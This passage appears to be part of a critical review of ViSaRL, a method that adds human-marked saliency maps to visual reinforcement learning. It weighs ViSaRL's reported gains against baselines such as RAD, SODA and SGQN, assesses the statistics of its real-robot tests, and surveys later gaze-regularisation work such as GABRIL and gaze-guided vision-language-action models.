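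Faucet Open makes the overall result harder to interpret. The full method raised success on this task from 18% to 62%, which accounts for nearly half of its total gain over RGB. But the plain CNN, without saliency or pretraining, reached 82%, and the CNN with a saliency channel reached 86%, so saliency recovered only part of what was lost in the change to a pretrained Transformer. Compared with the better of the two RGB-only encoders on each task, the full method's gains are 12, 10, −20 and 22 points, an average of 6. This is a demanding test because the baseline encoder is picked after the results are known, but it shows that the choice of encoder can matter as much as saliency.

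In *Pretrained Visual Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Williams and Polydoros (2024) also found that the best-performing approach depended on the task when they compared three pretrained encoders with a CNN trained from scratch. The two tasks, both from Meta-World, were pushing an object and opening a drawer. The pretrained encoders did, however, train faster and need less stored experience.

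### Would any extra map do?

The full method has twice as many input tokens as the RGB version, so the improvement could come from having any second input. Liang and colleagues checked this by replacing saliency with depth (the distance to each point) or surface normals (the direction each surface faces). Both describe the scene's geometry, which a robot arm could plausibly use.

Adding depth or surface normals to RGB did not help much. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rate in this comparison was 46.5% with RGB alone, 42% with RGB and depth, and 46% with RGB and surface normals. The only improvements were 4 and 6 points, both on Faucet Open. Adding saliency raised success in all twelve comparisons (three sets of inputs on four tasks), by at least 12 points each time. With saliency, the averages were 70.5% for RGB, 66% for RGB with depth, and 68% for RGB with surface normals, so depth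 and surface normals did not raise the average when saliency was present either.

This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the content of the saliency map matters. Depth and surface normals describe the table as fully as the handle, while a saliency map singles out a few objects. But the result doesn't show that a person has to make the map. A simulator has the exact positions of the gripper and handle, and could draw the same kind of patches on them automatically. If those maps worked equally well, the benefit would come from locating the right objects, and the person would contribute by naming them.

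### The 256% gain on DeepMind Control

The largest number in the paper is a 256% relative improvement in average return on the DeepMind Control Suite "when using saliency input". The published version has no table for this result. The first preprint, from March 2024, does have one, with these average scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CNN, plain RGB | 254 |
| RAD (random image alterations) | 904 |
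| CNN, RGB + saliency channel | 906 |
| Full ViSaRL | 937 |

Going from 254 to 906 is an increase of just under 257%, which is evidently the source of the claim. But RAD, which uses no saliency, raised the score from 254 to 904, an increase of 256%. These percentages are so large because plain SAC learns badly from pixels. Laskin and colleagues reported in 2020 that plain SAC averaged 218 over six tasks from this suite, while RAD averaged 898. Quadrupling plain SAC's score therefore only matches what random cropping had achieved four years earlier.

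The full method scores 937, a gain of about 4% over RAD, which is also the figure the paper gives. The maximum score is about 1,000, so there was little room for more, and the gain closes roughly a third of the gap between RAD and that maximum. These scenes contain one moving body and almost no clutter, so a saliency map has little to add. The suite is a better test of saliency when the background changes.

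### Does ViSaRL need less experience?

According to the abstract, ViSaRL also improves sample efficiency. The evidence is the learning curves, which plot success rate against the number of steps on the four Meta-World tasks. They partly support the claim. If the full method ends at 62% on Faucet Open and the RGB version at 18%, the full method must have passed 18% earlier, but the paper doesn't report how much earlier. Srinivas and colleagues measured sample efficiency more exactly for CURL, by counting the steps the best competing method needs to match CURL's score at 100,000 or 500,000 steps, but the ViSaRL paper reports no equivalent figure.

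The curves also leave out the images used in pretraining. The workshop version used 200,000, which would add 20% to the million steps of RL if each image took one step to collect. This matters little when comparing the Transformer versions, because they all need pretraining images, but it matters more when comparing them with a CNN or RAD, which start learning the task from their first image. Pretraining can make up for the extra images if one encoder serves many tasks, but ViSaRL trains on small datasets specific to each task.

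*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists better sample efficiency among the benefits of pretrained encoders. It also notes contrary evidence from model-based RL, in which an agent learns to predict its environment. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers this exception, which may not apply to ViSaRL because SAC doesn't learn to predict the environment.

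Where the images came from matters as well as how many there were. According to the workshop paper, they came from the replay buffer (the stored experience) of a SAC agent trained on the simulator's true state. Such an agent learns quickly, so the buffer probably includes many images of open drawers and doors. The encoder would then have seen the later stages of each task before the policy trained with it had reached them. A real robot has no access to the true state, and anyone who already had a successful agent like this would have less need for ViSaRL. The first preprint instead describes images from a random policy, which would be easy to collect but would rarely show an open drawer. Both accounts seem to refer to the same experiments, because no Meta-World score differs by more than one point between the workshop paper and the final one. The published algorithm allows any policy to collect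 the images, so it doesn't show which account is correct.

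## Changed scenes, a real robot arm and later comparisons

### New colours and moving backgrounds

If saliency teaches an encoder what to ignore, it should help most when the background changes. Liang and colleagues tested this on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang introduced in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020). Agents learn DeepMind Control tasks against the normal background, then perform them in altered versions without further training. The colour test changes the colours of the background, the floor and the body the agent controls. The video test replaces the sky with natural video. Each test also has a harder version, which the ViSaRL paper doesn't use.

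Hansen and Wang also proposed SODA (soft data augmentation), which needs no human labels. The policy learns from ordinary images, while a second task trains the same encoder to represent an image the same way after it has been blended equally with an unrelated photograph. The table adds SODA's published scores to the ViSaRL paper's comparison with CURL and RAD.

| Test | Task | CURL | RAD | ViSaRL | SODA |
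|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Walker, walk | 645 | 636 | 823 | 811 |
| Colours | Cartpole, swing up | 668 | 763 | 870 | 859 |
| Colours | Ball in cup, catch | 565 | 727 | 962 | 969 |
| Colours | Finger, spin | 781 | 789 | 823 | 855 |
| Videos | Walker, walk | 572 | 595 | 756 | 768 |
| Videos | Cartpole, swing up | 418 | 434 | 730 | 758 |
| Videos | Ball in cup, catch | 402 | 520 | 802 | 875 |
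| Videos | Finger, spin | 612 | 588 | 702 | 695 |

ViSaRL beats CURL and RAD in every row of the results table. The paper reports average gains of 19% with new colours and 35% with videos. Measured against the better baseline on each task, the colour gains average just under 20%, close to the reported figure. The video gains are 27%, 68%, 54% and 15%, which average 41%, so the reported 35% seems too low. In ordinary scenes, ViSaRL's lead over RAD was only about 4%.

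It is unclear how much of this is due to saliency. The full method has a Transformer, pretraining and a saliency map, all of which CURL and RAD lack, and the paper doesn't test a MultiMAE encoder with RGB alone on this benchmark. The Meta-World results can't show how such an encoder would do here, because switching from the CNN to the pretrained Transformer without saliency raised success by 66 points on one task and lowered it by 64 on another. The paper also doesn't report how accurate the saliency predictor is on altered images. The predictor's training included random colour changes, which may have prepared it for the colour test, but included nothing similar for videos.

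SODA needs no annotator and does about as well as ViSaRL. It averages 874 with new colours, compared with 870 for ViSaRL, and 774 with videos, compared with 748. Liang and colleagues cite Hansen and Wang for the benchmark and probably copied the colour scores for CURL and RAD from them, since the numbers are identical. Hansen and Wang's table also includes SODA's scores, but Liang and colleagues leave them out.

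### Saliency from the network itself

The ViSaRL paper also cites, but does not compare itself with, a method that uses saliency without any human marks. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, take the saliency map from the agent's own critic. Their method, SGQN, calculates how strongly the critic's estimate Q(s, a) responds to each pixel of the image s. It keeps the top 5% of pixels, or 2% on two of the tasks, as a mask M, and adds a penalty to the critic's training:

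[Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a)]².

Here s ⊙ M is the image with everything outside the mask blacked out. The penalty is small when the critic gives the same estimate for the masked image as for the full one. In a second task, the encoder receives an image blended with a photograph, as in SODA, and predicts the mask of the clean image.

On the same video test, SGQN scored 910 for walking, 761 for the cartpole, 950 for the ball and 956 for the finger. Its average of 894 is well above ViSaRL's 748. Both parts of SGQN contribute. Over five tasks, plain SAC averaged 321. Adding only the penalty raised the average to 647, adding only the second exercise raised it to 789, and adding both raised it to 906.

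The comparison is not entirely fair to ViSaRL. SGQN and SODA both blend photographs into their training images, which trains their encoders to ignore natural scenes, and the ViSaRL paper mentions no such training. The number of training steps may also differ. Bertoin and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps. The only table of RL settings in the ViSaRL paper lists a million steps in episodes of 500, but it may not describe these runs, because an agent can earn at most one point per step on these tasks and scores above 900 therefore require longer episodes. Even so, blending in photographs takes little effort, and anyone who mainly wants a policy to tolerate new backgrounds has good reason to try it before asking a person to mark images.

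Human marks could still have an advantage early in training, because they are useful from the start. SGQN relies on its first maps being reasonably good, even though they come from a critic that has learned very little. No one has combined human marks with SGQN on this benchmark.

Other methods have since made more progress on the harder video test, which also replaces the ground. Bertoin and colleagues reported 739 for SGQN on the walking task, where RAD scored 80. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports 920.

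### Forty rollouts on a real arm

For the real-robot experiment, Liang and colleagues used a Kinova Jaco 2 arm with six joints and a gripper, filmed from the front by a webcam. They trained the policy by behaviour cloning rather than RL, using 10 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The encoder's output and the arm's joint readings went into a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. The network learned to predict the demonstrator's movements by minimising the squared error. The team then ran each policy 10 times per task. Two of the tasks had distractor objects on the table.

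| Task | RGB only | RGB + saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up apple | 6/10 | 8/10 |
| Pick up red block, distractors | 4/10 | 7/10 |
| Put bread on plate | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Put apple in bowl, distractors | 1/10 | 6/10 |
| Total | 14/40 | 27/40 |

Both columns in this experiment use a MultiMAE encoder and only one has saliency, so it has the right control, which the background tests lacked. Success rises from 35% to 67.5%, the near doubling mentioned in the abstract. If saliency made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in only about 7 of 1,000 such experiments (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.007). Comparing the policies within each task and then combining the results gives almost the same p-value.

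No single task is enough to show a real difference. The largest gap, 1 success against 6, has a p-value of about 0.06, before any correction for picking the largest of four. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example of how little small samples can establish. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, but there was an 11% probability that the second was better, assuming all success rates were equally likely beforehand. The same calculation gives 18% for the Kinova's apple-picking task and about 0.2% for the pooled results.

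These calculations assume that every rollout of a policy on a given task has the same chance of success and that no rollout affects another. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) makes the same assumption and calls it standard. The assumption would fail if, for example, the team tested one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon under different light, or placed the apple more favourably for one of them. The exact test also assumes that the team didn't decide when to stop by watching the results, and it compares only particular trained policies. The ViSaRL paper doesn't report repeated training runs on the arm, and a second run from the same demonstrations could produce a better or worse policy.

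The experiment provides less evidence about distractors. Saliency added 8 successes in the 20 rollouts with distractors and 5 in the 20 without, a difference that could easily be chance. No task was run both with and without distractors, and the tasks differ in other ways too. A larger test could also record how far each attempt got. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that giving partial credit this way distinguishes competing policies with fewer rollouts than counting successes alone.

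### Gaze as a penalty during training

In the blog post for the USC Robotics and Autonomous Systems Center, Liang named recording natural gaze and using gaze against causal confusion as next steps. Bıyık's group took up both in July 2025. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses gaze for attention regularisation, which penalises the policy during training if its internal activity is concentrated in different places from the demonstrator's gaze.

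GABRIL first turns recorded gaze into a mask g for each frame. It places a Gaussian where the person was looking and adds fainter, slightly wider ones for the frames just before and after. Later frames are useful because people often look at an object shortly before it becomes important. The program then takes the output of the encoder's last convolutional layer, averages its strength at each location, applies a softmax so that the locations compete, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. If A is this activity map, the training loss is

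L = L_BC + λ · (average squared difference between A and g),

where L_BC is the ordinary behaviour-cloning error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best λ varied enormously, from 10 for Atari games to 0.0001 for driving.

The argument for the penalty is that a good demonstrator looks at what causes the right action and ignores things that only accompany it. A driver about to brake, for instance, should be looking at the red light, not the brake indicator on the dashboard. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy is immune to causal confusion if the misleading features don't affect gaze and the policy's representation contains nothing beyond the gaze map. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a policy needs to know the colour of the light as well as its location.

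Because the penalty applies only during training, the finished policy needs neither an eye tracker nor a saliency predictor. ViSaRL runs its predictor on every frame. This adds little delay on the Kinova arm, since the predictor takes about 0.01 seconds and the policy acts five times a second. The greater benefit of a training-only signal is having one less network that can fail. If ViSaRL's predictor misses the apple under new lighting, the policy receives a misleading map. But a policy without a map gets no new guidance in an unfamiliar scene. That guidance may be valuable, because ViSaRL did better in Meta-World when it used saliency during RL as well as in pretraining.

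Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games with an eye tracker below the screen. They tested each method on the normal games and on "confounded" versions, whose training images also displayed the player's previous action, so a policy could learn to repeat that action instead of playing the game. For each game, they trained eight policies per method and ran each 100 times. The table shows the average change in score relative to plain behaviour cloning.

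| Method | Normal games | Confounded games |
|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL's extra channel, with gaze | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| GABRIL | +13.0% | +27.1% |
| GABRIL with gaze-guided dropout | +22.7% | +32.7% |

Gaze-guided dropout, an earlier method, uses gaze to decide which parts of the network's activity to switch off at random during training. It gained 9.6% and 17.9% on its own, so the two uses of gaze complement each other.

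The result for ViSaRL is poor, but the team tested only one version of the method. They added a gaze map to the image as an extra input channel and trained by imitation, without clicks, MultiMAE pretraining, a frozen encoder or RL. The average also depends heavily on one game, the confounded version of Breakout, where the channel cut the score from 5.0 to 1.3. Without Breakout, the channel's average would be about 4% above behaviour cloning in the confounded games, but still about 7% below it in the normal games. The test is good evidence against simply adding a gaze channel to behaviour cloning, but weak evidence about the full ViSaRL method.

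GABRIL doesn't eliminate causal confusion either. It beat behaviour cloning in 14 of the 15 confounded games, but in 11 of them it still scored lower than behaviour cloning did in the normal version. In DemonAttack, for example, displaying the previous action cut behaviour cloning's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised it only to 437.

The team also recorded 71 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator, with 20 demonstrations of each of 10 tasks. GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light, more than any other method tested. These figures are less certain than the Atari results because the team trained only one policy per method. Gong and colleagues later kept this kind of penalty but replaced the recorded gaze with automatically generated maps.

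### Gaze in larger robot models

Researchers have since applied the idea to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Some of these models use gaze while the robot is working. In *Gaze2Act* (2026), a person looks at one of several similar objects to show a humanoid robot which one to handle. In two papers from the University of Hong Kong, the models use gaze only in training, as GABRIL does.

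Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, had no recorded gaze for their robot data, so they used an existing network to predict where a person would look. Using these predictions raised average success from 82.0% to 90.8% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On three real tasks, success rose by 8 to 12 percentage points.

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used recorded gaze instead. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen with an eye tracker, and produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The operator saw one camera view at a time, but the model uses several, so the team calculated where each gaze point would fall in the other views. When this failed, as it did for roughly a quarter of the wrist-camera images, the program set the gaze point to the centre of the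 image.

A VLA's attention is a set of weights, one for each image patch, that add up to 1. The training loss compares these weights S with the share of gaze G on each patch:

L = L_action + λ Σⱼ Gⱼ log(Gⱼ / Sⱼ).

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. It grows quickly when the model gives very little weight to a patch that people looked at a lot.

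Pani and colleagues tested each method on 18 real tasks, with 100 rollouts per task. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6% with gaze, and every task improved, by between 3 and 25 points. With 1,800 rollouts per method, this evidence is much stronger than the Kinova's 40. Half of the rollouts involved changes such as moved objects or new distractors. Success rose from 40.3% to 50.3% in those rollouts and from 55.8% to 66.8% under familiar conditions. Gaze helped about equally in both settings, and success was still about 16 points lower when the scene changed. This doesn't fit well with the idea that learning where to look mainly protects a policy from changes in the scene.

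To find out whether the gaze itself mattered, the team trained the same model with other attention targets on six of the tasks:

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

The last two targets did worse than no target, so not every constraint on the model's attention helps. The penalty also has to be small. With recorded gaze, the success rate was the 73.5% in the table when λ was 0.001, but it fell to 58.0% when λ was 0.01, slightly below the model without gaze.

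The simulated results are harder to interpret. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, recorded gaze raised success from 57.9% to 69.6%, but Pani and Yang's model reached 85.9% on them without gaze. The two papers used different set-ups, so recorded gaze may not explain the lower scores, but its gain was over a weak baseline. The real-robot comparison between recorded and predicted gaze is more informative because everything else stayed the same. Recorded gaze did better on all six tasks, while predicted gaze gave a little over half the improvement without an eye tracker.
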